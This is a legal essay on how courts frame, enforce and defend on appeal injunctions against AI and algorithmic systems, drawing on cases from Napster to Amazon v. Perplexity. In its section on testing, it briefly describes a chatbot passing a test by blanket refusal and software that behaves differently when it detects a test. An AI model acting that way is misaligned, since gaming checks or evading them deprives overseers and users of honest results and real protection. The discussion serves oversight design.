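Contempt law works best when disobedience is easy to recognise. If a judge orders a landowner not to cut down an oak and the oak is later found felled, the breach is fairly clear. Disobedience is harder to recognise with a chatbot, which can produce a forbidden reply even though its maker has done everything the judge intended.

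Suppose an order allows one harmful conversation in 10,000, and teenagers have 3 million conversations with the product in a month. A product exactly at the limit will produce about 300 harmful ones. If the plaintiff's lawyer brings 40 genuine screenshots of harmful conversations to court, they are not evidence that the company exceeded the limit. They don't show that it complied either, because the lawyer may have found only a small part of the total.

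If the judge had written "never" instead, all 300 conversations would be breaches, and the contempt hearing would be about whether the company had taken all reasonable steps. The technical dispute the judge avoided at the start would then come up at that hearing, where doubts count in the company's favour.

A single reply can still be strong evidence if the records explain it. If the company's logs show that an engineer switched off the filter on Tuesday to make the product faster, and the harmful reply came on Wednesday, the judge doesn't need a failure rate. The plaintiff should therefore ask for the version history and the filter's logs as well as more screenshots.

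### Napster and the demand for zero

Courts dealt with an imperfect filter in the Napster case. Napster let people copy music files from one another's computers, using a central index to find them. Record companies sued, and on July 26, 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel barred Napster from copying their recordings or helping others to do so, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The appeals court thought an injunction was justified but told her to narrow it.

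Judge Robert Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, described the revised injunction. For each song, the record companies had to give Napster the artist, the title, a certificate of ownership, and the name of at least one file on the index containing the song. Napster then had to keep searching the index and block every file containing that song. Both sides had to take reasonable steps to find variations in spelling.

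Patel required regular reports from both sides, held several hearings on compliance and appointed a technical adviser. Napster blocked much of the listed music, but its filter checked only file names, and users got round it by renaming files. After three months, Patel was not satisfied with Napster's compliance.

Napster then installed a different filter that recognised the sound of a recording, whatever its file was called. It voluntarily switched off file transfers while its engineers fixed the faults. The law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in *Free Culture* (2004) that Napster told Patel the technology could block 99.4 per cent of the material identified as infringing. She ordered Napster to keep transfers off until it could do better, saying "The standard is, to get it down to zero."

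Napster appealed, arguing that Judge Patel had imposed a new "zero tolerance" standard and had handed too much of her job to the adviser. Judge Beezer rejected both arguments. The adviser had never made his own findings about compliance. The zero tolerance standard applied only to songs the record companies had properly listed, and it meant that Napster "must do everything feasible" to block those. Patel had found that Napster could make the new filter more effective, so she was entitled to keep the service shut down.

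Beezer's reading is more reasonable than what Patel said, but it sets a different standard. A company that had done everything feasible and still missed 0.6 per cent would fail Patel's standard even though it met his. Beezer upheld the shutdown without saying what percentage would have been enough, or how Napster could prove that no feasible improvements remained. Lessig thought that a court unwilling to accept 99.4 per cent was at war with file sharing itself rather than infringement.

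The 99.4 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether she was too strict, because the number of copies getting through also depended on how often users tried to share listed songs. The figure also came from Napster. A judge given such a figure should ask what it is a percentage of and who calculated it.

Judge Patel could keep Napster offline without holding it in contempt because her order was preliminary and she could modify it as facts changed. The appeals court would interfere only if she had misunderstood the law or abused her discretion. Napster never reopened its free service, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. A judge could also keep an AI company's system offline without finding the company in contempt, even if it had a decent filter and had been trying to comply.

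### *United States v. Meta* and the variance target

Twenty years later, the US Justice Department accepted in writing that an algorithm would sometimes fail. It had accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act through the software that decides which Facebook users see a housing ad. Even if a landlord aimed an ad at everybody in a city, the software might show it mostly to one sex or race. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2022. It paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*.

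The important part of the deal was Meta's promise to build a "Variance Reduction System". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contained no numerical targets because the system did not exist yet. Meta's staff had to report to the government every month on developing and testing it, and the two sides had until mid-December to agree on targets. If they couldn't, the settlement would become void at the end of the year and the government could go back to suing. This gave the engineers time to find out what was achievable, but it also meant the targets depended partly on Meta's own results.

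Variance is the difference between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did. Say a landlord advertises a flat, and women make up 52 per cent of the eligible audience. (The agreement gives more weight to users who have seen more ads in the past thirty days.) Meta displays the ad 2,000 times, 1,240 of them to women, which is 62 per cent. The variance is

½ × (|52 − 62| + |48 − 38|) = 10 per cent

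In other words, Meta would have to move a tenth of the displays, or 200, from women to men to match the eligible audience.

The targets specify how many ads must stay under a given variance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), a letter to the judge, set them out in three stages. The table gives the targets for ads displayed more than 1,000 times, with the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported for May to August 2024.

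| Share of ads that must meet the limit | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 | Result in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The ad for the flat just meets the 10 per cent limit but not the 5 per cent one. However, no single ad can put Meta in breach. From the end of 2023, 8.3 per cent of the larger ads could exceed the 10 per cent limit for sex by any amount. A tenant who found one badly skewed ad would have proved nothing about compliance, which is the right result for a system that makes a huge number of separate decisions.

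Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented. Every four months Meta reported its figures and Guidehouse checked them. Meta met some early targets narrowly. In the last months of 2023, 81.3 per cent of ads displayed at least 300 times met the 10 per cent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 per cent, according to a report published by the Justice Department. By mid-2024 Meta was exceeding every target. Court supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026.

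### What the reviewer could not check

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's, with a difference of 0.0 per cent on every line. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It had no data on individual users from the period, so it created an artificial data set to test Meta's method. The match shows that Meta's arithmetic was right, but not that Meta had counted the displays correctly.

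Guidehouse did look for weak points. It found, for instance, that the random noise Meta adds to protect users' privacy could sometimes make the results look better, and that Meta had left some displays out of the calculation because it couldn't estimate the viewer's race. Guidehouse concluded that neither was large enough to change the outcome. The settlement also let Guidehouse ask for any further information it needed, with a judge to settle disputes, so some of these limits on its review may have come from how the parties understood its job.

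Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying ads, which Guidehouse had not done, and reported the results in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, at $20 each, for things such as golf, hair products and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 per cent with the system off and below 10 per cent with it on.

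Outsiders therefore have some evidence that the system works, though it is imperfect. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average of the ads that ran with the system on, which somewhat favours those ads. They also found that ads with the system on reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average and cost the advertiser about 12 per cent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on. Meta could therefore meet the target by showing an ad for a flat to fewer people in both groups.

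The target has other gaps. It counts displays rather than people, so if men and women are equally eligible, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman scores as perfectly balanced. It also counts every ad equally, however often it is shown. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving the largest 19 per cent out of the race target would exclude 79 per cent of all displays. They did not find that Meta had done this, but Meta could have done it and still met Guidehouse's pass mark. They suggest separate targets for large and small ads, which would take little extra work to add.

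Imana and colleagues' best evidence for court supervision is a comparison with what Meta did voluntarily. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label and with none. When labelled as housing, it went to an audience that was 43 to 44 per cent Black. The figure was 55 to 60 per cent with a job or credit label and 60 to 65 per cent with no label, so the voluntary version achieved rather little. The gap between the court-supervised and voluntary versions is large, but one ad shown to three audiences is too little evidence to put a number on the effect of a court order.

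Enforcement would have been slow if Meta had missed a target. After one failure, Meta had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. The parties could start the formal dispute procedure only after failures in two consecutive four-month periods, and the government then had to allow 60 days for talks before going to the judge. That is about ten months from the start of the first failed period. Such a delay may suit an advertising system, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm could hurt many people in that time.

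### The Dutch order against Grok

A court in Amsterdam took less than three months to stop a feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company launched an image editor on December 29, 2025, and users of the social network X soon asked it to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online sexual abuse, went to court with a victims' fund because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

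The judge heard the case on March 12, 2026 in summary proceedings, the Dutch procedure for urgent requests. xAI said it had already taken measures. According to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*, Offlimits showed the court how Grok could still produce topless images from photographs of clothed women, and nude images of children. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports that the plaintiffs had used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, and that the court dismissed xAI's claim.

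This is a good use of a single example. xAI was arguing that the problem had been dealt with, and the video was direct evidence against that, though one successful attempt would not have established a failure rate.

On March 26 the judge banned the companies from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material there. The companies had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and X may not offer Grok while people can still use it to make the illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) gives the €10 million maximum for each of the three defendants, xAI and two companies behind X.

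Under a Dutch penalty of this kind, unlike American contempt, the judge sets the amount in the original order, and it falls due without a second ruling if the defendant disobeys. The money goes to the claimant, who sends a bailiff to collect it. If the company denies a breach, it can go to court, where the claimant has to prove one. The company can also ask the court to lift or reduce the penalty if it finds compliance impossible. This process is much quicker than contempt when the breach is obvious, but it gives less protection to a company that has made a real effort to comply and still fails occasionally.

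The Grok order has no threshold, so on a literal reading one image on one day costs €100,000. Compliance also depends on where the woman in a photograph lives and whether she has consented, neither of which the software can detect. Offlimits, the claimant, concludes that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. The order doesn't say this, but it is hard to see how else the company could be sure of obeying. Since the function is undressing people, switching it off for everyone harms legitimate users less than a ban on most other features would.

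The €10 million maximum weakens the penalty, because a company that ignored the order would reach it after 100 days and owe nothing more. For a company of xAI's size, the ban on offering Grok through X is probably the more serious threat. No payment or appeal seems to have been reported, and the European Commission was still investigating Grok in December.

### RealPage and limits on data

In some cases a court can check what goes into a system more easily than what comes out. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and so helped them avoid competing on price. Nobody knows what the rents would have been without the software, so a limit on its recommendations would have been very hard to write.

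The consent order the two sides proposed in November 2025 restricts the data RealPage's software may use. When the software recommends a rent, it may not draw on competitors' confidential information. RealPage may train its models on such information only if it is at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

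Tenants can't tell from a rent of $1,850 which data produced it, so these terms would be almost useless without a monitor inside the company. The monitor can read the dates on the training data. The monitor could also take a test copy of the software and change a competitor's confidential rents and nothing else. If the recommendation changes, the software is using data it should not have. This test doesn't require an opinion about the right rent, and even one clear failure would be evidence of a breach, because the recommendation should not change at all.

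A company can comply with every limit on the data it uses and still produce the result the plaintiff wanted to prevent. RealPage's software, for example, might keep rents high using public listings. To prevent that result, the plaintiff also needs a limit on the output.

### When an update escapes the old order

Most AI companies will have changed their product by the time a court holds a contempt hearing. They may then argue that the order applied only to the old version. The leading American decision on redesigned products is *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), which concerned digital video recorders.

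In 2006 a jury found that EchoStar's recorders infringed TiVo's patent. The judge ordered EchoStar to stop selling the infringing recorders and any others "not more than colorably different", meaning different only on the surface. EchoStar also had to disable the recording function in almost all the infringing machines that customers already had.

EchoStar rewrote the software instead. It said that fifteen engineers had spent 8,000 hours on the new design, and it had a legal opinion that the result did not infringe. It sent the update to customers' recorders and left the recording function on. The judge held EchoStar in contempt for violating both terms of the order and imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million.

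The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, treated the two terms separately. On the first, it said that a judge must ask whether the company has significantly changed the features the plaintiff used to prove infringement. If so, the plaintiff has to bring a new case. If not, the judge must still check that the new version infringes before finding contempt. The trial judge had used an older test, so the court set aside the first contempt finding. It upheld the second because EchoStar had been told to disable recording and hadn't. The court said that EchoStar should have appealed at the time if it thought the term went too far, and that good faith was no excuse. EchoStar and its sister company Dish soon settled for $500 million.

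A version of this test could work for AI if the judge compares the models on whatever made the company liable. A retrained model may differ from its predecessor in every weight and still give the same advice about hiding an eating disorder. If the plaintiff won by proving that behaviour, the judge should compare the behaviour of the two models, and the company's 8,000 hours of engineering are irrelevant. If the plaintiff won because the company had trained on stolen diaries, a new model trained without them is significantly different even if it behaves identically.

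*TiVo* is a patent case, and a judge enforcing another kind of order will start from the order's wording. The order about Juniper avoids most of the problem because it covers later versions and requires a test before each one reaches teenagers. The judge then only has to decide whether the new version passed. The second term of the order against EchoStar did something similar by naming a function instead of a design, but it required EchoStar to switch off recording even if there was a lawful way to provide it.

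### Who runs the test

Napster and Meta faced similar problems, but the main difference is that Meta knew the number it had to reach, so it could plan for it and the government could tell whether it had succeeded. Patel had an adviser and regular reports but no figure to compare the reports with, so she kept asking for more until the service was offline.

A numerical target also gives the company a reason to improve the number without fixing the underlying problem. Meta's target could be gamed in several ways, which the Justice Department could have found by having someone look for them before it signed. For a chatbot, this would mean asking an expert how a company might pass the test without protecting anybody. Juniper's maker, for example, might have passed by having the chatbot refuse to discuss food.

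Whoever checks the result needs to produce some data independently. Guidehouse could recalculate Meta's figures exactly, but Imana and colleagues found things it had missed by spending $20 an ad. The two approaches work best together. A reviewer inside the company can see how often something happens across millions of users, and test accounts opened without the company's knowledge can show whether its records match what users get. The accounts have to be secret because software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, polluting less in the laboratory than on the road.

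The judge can also decide in advance what follows a failed test. If Juniper failed, the company might have fourteen days to repair and retest it. If it failed again, the company would pay a daily fine until it passed, and would have to switch the chatbot off for under-18s in the meantime. Because the company could stop the fine by complying, it should count as civil rather than criminal under *Bagwell*. Fourteen days is a long time to leave a dangerous fault unrepaired, so the order should let the plaintiff ask for an immediate hearing if the expert thinks someone is likely to be seriously hurt before the retest.

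## Why such orders are suspended, narrowed or reversed on appeal

If a judge ordered Juniper's maker to test its chatbot and switch it off for teenagers after a second failure, the company would probably appeal long before the first test. In federal court, a company can appeal a preliminary injunction at once, though it usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order. The appeal judges hear no witnesses and normally work from the record (the evidence and filings the trial judge had). How far they defer to the trial judge depends on the kind of mistake the company alleges.

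### What appeal judges defer to

| What the company challenges | Example | How closely the appeal judges look |
|---|---|---|
| A question of law | Whether a computer fraud law covers an AI shopping agent | They decide it afresh |
| A finding of fact | Whether a filter blocks 98 per cent of forbidden requests | They accept it unless it is clearly wrong |
| The decision to grant the order | Whether the harm to users justifies switching off a feature | They interfere only if the judge abused their discretion |

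When Ninth Circuit judges review an order for "abuse of discretion", they first check whether the trial judge identified the correct legal rule. If so, they ask whether the judge applied it in a way that was illogical, implausible or without support in the record.

Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who decides facts without a jury to state them separately from the legal conclusions, including in rulings on preliminary injunctions. Appeal judges must accept those findings unless they are clearly erroneous. Justice Byron White explained in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that if the trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible, an appeals court can't reverse it merely because it would have weighed the evidence differently.

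Technical findings get the same protection. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), a patent case about a multiple sclerosis drug, experts disagreed at trial about what a chemist would understand by "molecular weight". The Supreme Court held that the patent's meaning was ultimately a legal question, but that appeal judges had to accept the trial judge's findings about chemists' understanding unless they were clearly wrong. In an AI case, a finding that a filter missed 30 of 2,000 agreed requests would be hard to overturn, while a statement that the product is "dangerous" would give appeal judges much less to defer to.

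### How a company gets a stay

An appeal doesn't suspend a federal injunction. The company has to ask for a stay, normally from the trial judge first and then from the appeals court. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the case of a man from Cameroon who was fighting deportation, Chief Justice Roberts listed four things for judges to consider:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal
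- whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
- whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties
- where the public interest lies

The first two factors for a stay matter most, and the company must show more than a mere possibility of winning. The list resembles the *Winter* test, but the burden is now on the company that lost. Appeals courts also issue administrative stays, which last just long enough for the judges to read the papers.

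A company ordered to withdraw a popular model can easily show irreparable harm, because customers who leave may never come back. It would struggle to show such harm from an order to lock one account. Narrow orders are therefore harder to suspend, as well as easier to defend.

State rules can be more generous to the party appealing. In California, an appeal automatically suspends a mandatory injunction but not a prohibitory one. A company ordered to retrain its chatbot can therefore delay doing so for months just by appealing.

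### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the agent was not welcome. Amazon also complained that Comet sent the same identifying text as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the agent from a human customer and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

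PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) describes the preliminary injunction Judge Maxine Chesney granted on March 9, 2026. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data it had obtained this way, including copies held by its suppliers, and file a declaration that it had complied. Chesney defined "AI agents" as any software deployed through Comet that could act on websites "autonomously or semi-autonomously" for a user.

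Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market valuation. Chesney required none, since the order affected only one use of Comet and the record didn't let her estimate the resulting loss. The order's narrow scope justifies rejecting the $1 billion figure, but the difficulty of estimating the loss is a poor reason to require no bond at all. If the order had taken effect and later proved wrong, Perplexity would have had no bond to recover its losses from.

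The order never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17, the day the ban was due to begin, that the appeals court had put it on hold for the whole appeal. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that one judge at the June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a law much older than AI agents.

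On August 4 the court set the injunction aside. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. He reasoned that the agent was a tool and that Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Because the law also creates criminal offences, Smith resolved any ambiguity against liability. He worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent to shop.

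This was a legal ruling, so Chesney's view of the law got no deference. Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses had said that the agent "may not select the best price" or delivery method, which he thought too abstract to show that Amazon would lose customers' goodwill. On security, Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

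Chesney had found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity would keep doing what Amazon objected to. That reasoning works only if the conduct is probably unlawful, so it failed when the legal claim did. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) calls Chesney's conclusions on harm and fairness "thin and largely circular". Smith was slightly less critical, noting that she had at least discussed each factor.

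The handling of the technical facts is more troubling. Smith quoted the clearest description of how Comet works from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and four other organisations that were not parties to the case. He added that the parties described the system in the same way. But nobody had tested the brief through cross-examination, and Chesney's short order contained no finding about which computers communicated with each other. Such a finding, made after a hearing with an engineer from each side, would have given the appeal judges a better factual basis for their decision.

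Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's fact finding (MLex, 2026). That argument was weak, because Chesney had made no finding on the disputed point and the meaning of "access" was for the appeal judges to decide. The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, the courts may have worked for five months from an inaccurate account of the product.

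Smith limited the ruling to the hacking laws and to the technology as the filings presented it. He did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity could control the agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of agents do for their users, making the cases expensive and their results inconsistent.

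The requirement to destroy data was perhaps the riskiest term of Chesney's order. Without the stay, Perplexity might have had to destroy the data months before the Ninth Circuit decided that the company had probably not broken the law. An order to seal the data would have protected Amazon's customers in the meantime.

### A plant closed for two days

Even a long trial doesn't guarantee that an order will survive. In the 1970s Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, and Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The federal government and several states sued. Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over nine months, found that the fibres could cause cancer, and on April 20, 1974 ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which closed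 the plant.

The plant reopened within days. Time's *Pollution the Classic Case* describes how three appeal judges met at night in a restaurant in Springfield, Missouri, and granted an emergency stay. On June 4, after a proper hearing, Judge Myron Bright (1974), in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States*, extended the stay on the conditions that it last 70 days and that the company prepare a plan to end the pollution (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). At 67,000 tons of waste a day, the stay allowed up to 4.7 million more tons into the lake.

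Bright's panel thought the plaintiffs had failed to prove "that a demonstrable health hazard exists". It criticised Lord for resolving every uncertainty in favour of health. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minnesota v. Reserve Mining Company*, the Court refused to lift the stay, but four Justices said the plaintiffs could ask again if the appeal was still undecided on January 31, 1975. Justice William Douglas would have lifted the stay at once because Lord had made detailed findings about the danger.

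Much of the medical evidence that the appeal judges relied on came from Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist whom Lord had appointed as both technical adviser and impartial witness. Brown took part in a study comparing tissue from dead residents of Duluth with tissue from people in Houston, who had not drunk the lake water. The Duluth samples were virtually free of fibres that could have come from the plant. Brown could not say as a scientist that the discharges would increase cancer, but as a doctor he thought that people should remove a known human carcinogen from their air and water if they could.

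In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (March 1975), the full appeals court accepted both parts of his evidence. The judges could not find that harm was more likely than not, but they thought there was enough reason for medical concern to justify an order. They gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land or close the plant. They considered the dust in the air a more significant threat than the water, so they required the company to take immediate steps to reduce the dust.

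Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* describes the court as weighing a danger that was neither "imminent" nor "certain" against the economic damage of closing a plant that produced 12 per cent of the country's iron ore. This is close to Posner's approach. A small chance of many cancers was worth preventing, but closing the plant would have eliminated thousands of jobs at once, and changing the process could remove most of the danger at lower cost.

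The compromise took much longer than intended. The company and the state could not agree on a site, so a new trial judge set a final deadline of July 7, 1977 for ending the dumping. The appeals court upheld the deadline in October 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976). After further extensions, the dumping ended in 1980, six years after Lord's order. Early follow-up studies found no clear increase in cancer in Duluth, though cancers linked to asbestos can take decades to appear. Lord's critics can argue that the risk did not justify closure, while his supporters can argue that allowing a "reasonable time" without a firm date let the company continue for years.

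Like Reserve, an AI company will often have a process that poses a serious but uncertain hazard and that it could change. The 1975 decision helps plaintiffs more than companies usually admit, because it upheld an order without proof that anyone had fallen ill. It also helps companies by allowing them time to make the change. A judge can require the change, address the most dangerous part first, and set a deadline that is extended only if the company proves it needs longer.

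### *Monsanto v. Geertson* and the narrower order

The appeal judges thought Lord was wrong to demand an immediate end to the discharges when the company could have changed its process. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court reversed a ban for a similar reason. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture allowed farmers to plant alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller. Conventional growers, who feared that bees would carry the modified genes into their crops, sued because the department had not first prepared a full environmental impact statement.

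Judge Charles Breyer agreed. He set aside the department's approval and ordered it to prepare the statement. The department proposed allowing some planting in the meantime under conditions such as minimum distances between modified and ordinary fields. Breyer refused and banned almost all new planting of the crop nationwide until the statement was ready.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven members of the court, held that both the ban on planting and the bar on partial approval went too far. The department might, for example, have approved planting far from any of the plaintiffs' farms, and the plaintiffs could have sued again if it approved too much. The nationwide planting ban was unnecessary because setting aside the approval already made new planting unlawful, and a court has no reason to add an injunction when a less drastic remedy solves the problem.

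Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought Breyer had good reason to doubt that the government could enforce the proposed conditions. He also thought that genes which had spread to other fields might be impossible to remove. His objection matters for AI because a narrower order may not protect anyone if it can't be enforced. If a developer offers to restrict a dangerous model to approved customers, the judge should ask how it will check them and what happens if a customer copies the weights. The judge can still refuse the narrower order, but only after finding facts that show it wouldn't work.

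### Orders wider than the plaintiff needs

*Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) adds a different limit. Several federal judges had blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, not only for the people who sued but for everyone in the country. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six Justices, held that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may be no broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

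Complete relief for a plaintiff can still help other people. Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The only workable order is to turn the music down, which also helps everyone else on the street.

If a chatbot's weights make it encourage delusions, the company may have no way to correct this for the plaintiff alone. More often, the company can separate users by account, age or region, and a judge who orders a change for everyone then needs to explain why an order covering only the plaintiff would not be enough. If a chatbot falsely tells strangers that a man is a criminal, he needs an order covering every user, because any of them could see the false statement. But someone who finds the chatbot addictive may need only his own account closed.

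The case concerned orders against the government, and lawyers can argue about how strictly it applies to a company. Barrett based her reasoning on the traditional powers of courts of equity, which federal judges also use against private defendants. The decision doesn't bind state courts applying state law, such as the New Mexico court in Meta's case. It also left class actions available, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order again on behalf of a class of affected children.

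A class of chatbot users would be harder to put together because its members would need to share a problem that one order could solve, and a judge might doubt that a lonely adult and a 13-year-old with an eating disorder share one. A state attorney general suing to protect the public can usually ask for a broader order, but should still have to prove harm as broad as the order.

### Free speech

An order that forbids future speech is a prior restraint, which American judges treat with particular suspicion. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal sheet, although people it had libelled could still sue for damages. In 1971 the court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government must meet a heavy burden to justify such a restraint, even when it cites national security.

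Judges are more willing to restrain technical information if they think it could cause harm directly. In 1979 Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. A plaintiff who wants to stop the release of a model's weights will rely on *Corley*, and the developer will point out that similar material was published despite Warren's order.

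Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been confiding in its chatbot, killed himself. The company argued that free-speech law barred the claim. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

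Companies have a reasonable case that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. People read them for information and ideas, as they read books, and the right to receive these doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote them. Engineers also choose which values and opinions to train into a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a chatbot's maker can claim to make similar choices.

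However, nobody at the company decides to send a particular reply, and the engineers may be appalled by it. Barrett raised this problem in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a company is still expressing anything when an AI system makes the decisions by its own criteria. Some output, such as child sexual abuse images and true threats, would be unprotected even if a person had written or drawn it. The users' rights seem the stronger argument for protection, because they don't depend on finding a human message in the output.

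Judges restricted AI systems in 2026 without settling how far such orders can go. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, Judge Kahn ordered the account locked without discussing the company's *Packingham* argument, as far as Volokh could tell. In the Meta case, Judge Biedscheid declined to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms, partly to protect lawful content, but did order Meta to stop sexual chatbot conversations involving minors. Meta's planned appeal may give a higher court a chance to clarify those limits.

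Wording an order precisely can also make it harder to defend under free-speech law. The order about Juniper forbids the chatbot to give advice on how to hide an eating disorder. Engineers need that detail, but judges examine a restriction more severely when it depends on what someone says. If the replies count as speech, the plaintiff would probably have to show that there is a compelling reason for the order and that nothing less restrictive would work. Protecting children from this advice could well be a compelling reason. An order to limit the length of sessions or stop late-night notifications would face an easier test, though it might protect fewer children.

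A judge who has held a trial and found particular output unlawful can forbid its repetition more safely than a judge who has seen only a few declarations. Before trial, a judge would do better to restrict a feature or an account, if that is enough to prevent the injury.

### A record that can survive an appeal

Each of these orders was suspended, narrowed or reversed on appeal because the trial judge had not made a necessary finding, or had made one without enough evidence. The table uses Juniper to show what a judge's findings would need to cover.

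| Finding | What the judge might write about Juniper | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| A named harm | Teenagers who follow its advice on hiding an eating disorder get treatment later | *Amazon v. Perplexity*: a possibly worse shopping experience was too abstract |
| Proof linking the harm to the system | The advice appeared in 45 of 5,000 test conversations, and two doctors treated patients who had followed it | *Reserve Mining* (1974): the stay judges saw no proven health hazard |
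| Alternatives considered | A filter on its own still let through 20 such conversations, so the company must also retrain the model | *Monsanto*: a narrower remedy could have met the risk |
| Technical feasibility | Engineers from both sides expect retraining to take six weeks | *Reserve Mining* (1975): the company needed time to change its process |
| Effects on other users | Adults keep the present version, and Juniper still answers 97 per cent of harmless questions from teenagers | *CASA*: relief should not go further than the plaintiffs need |
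| A date for review | The parties return in 90 days with new test results | *Reserve Mining*: the stay had a time limit, but the final clean-up dragged on until 1980 |

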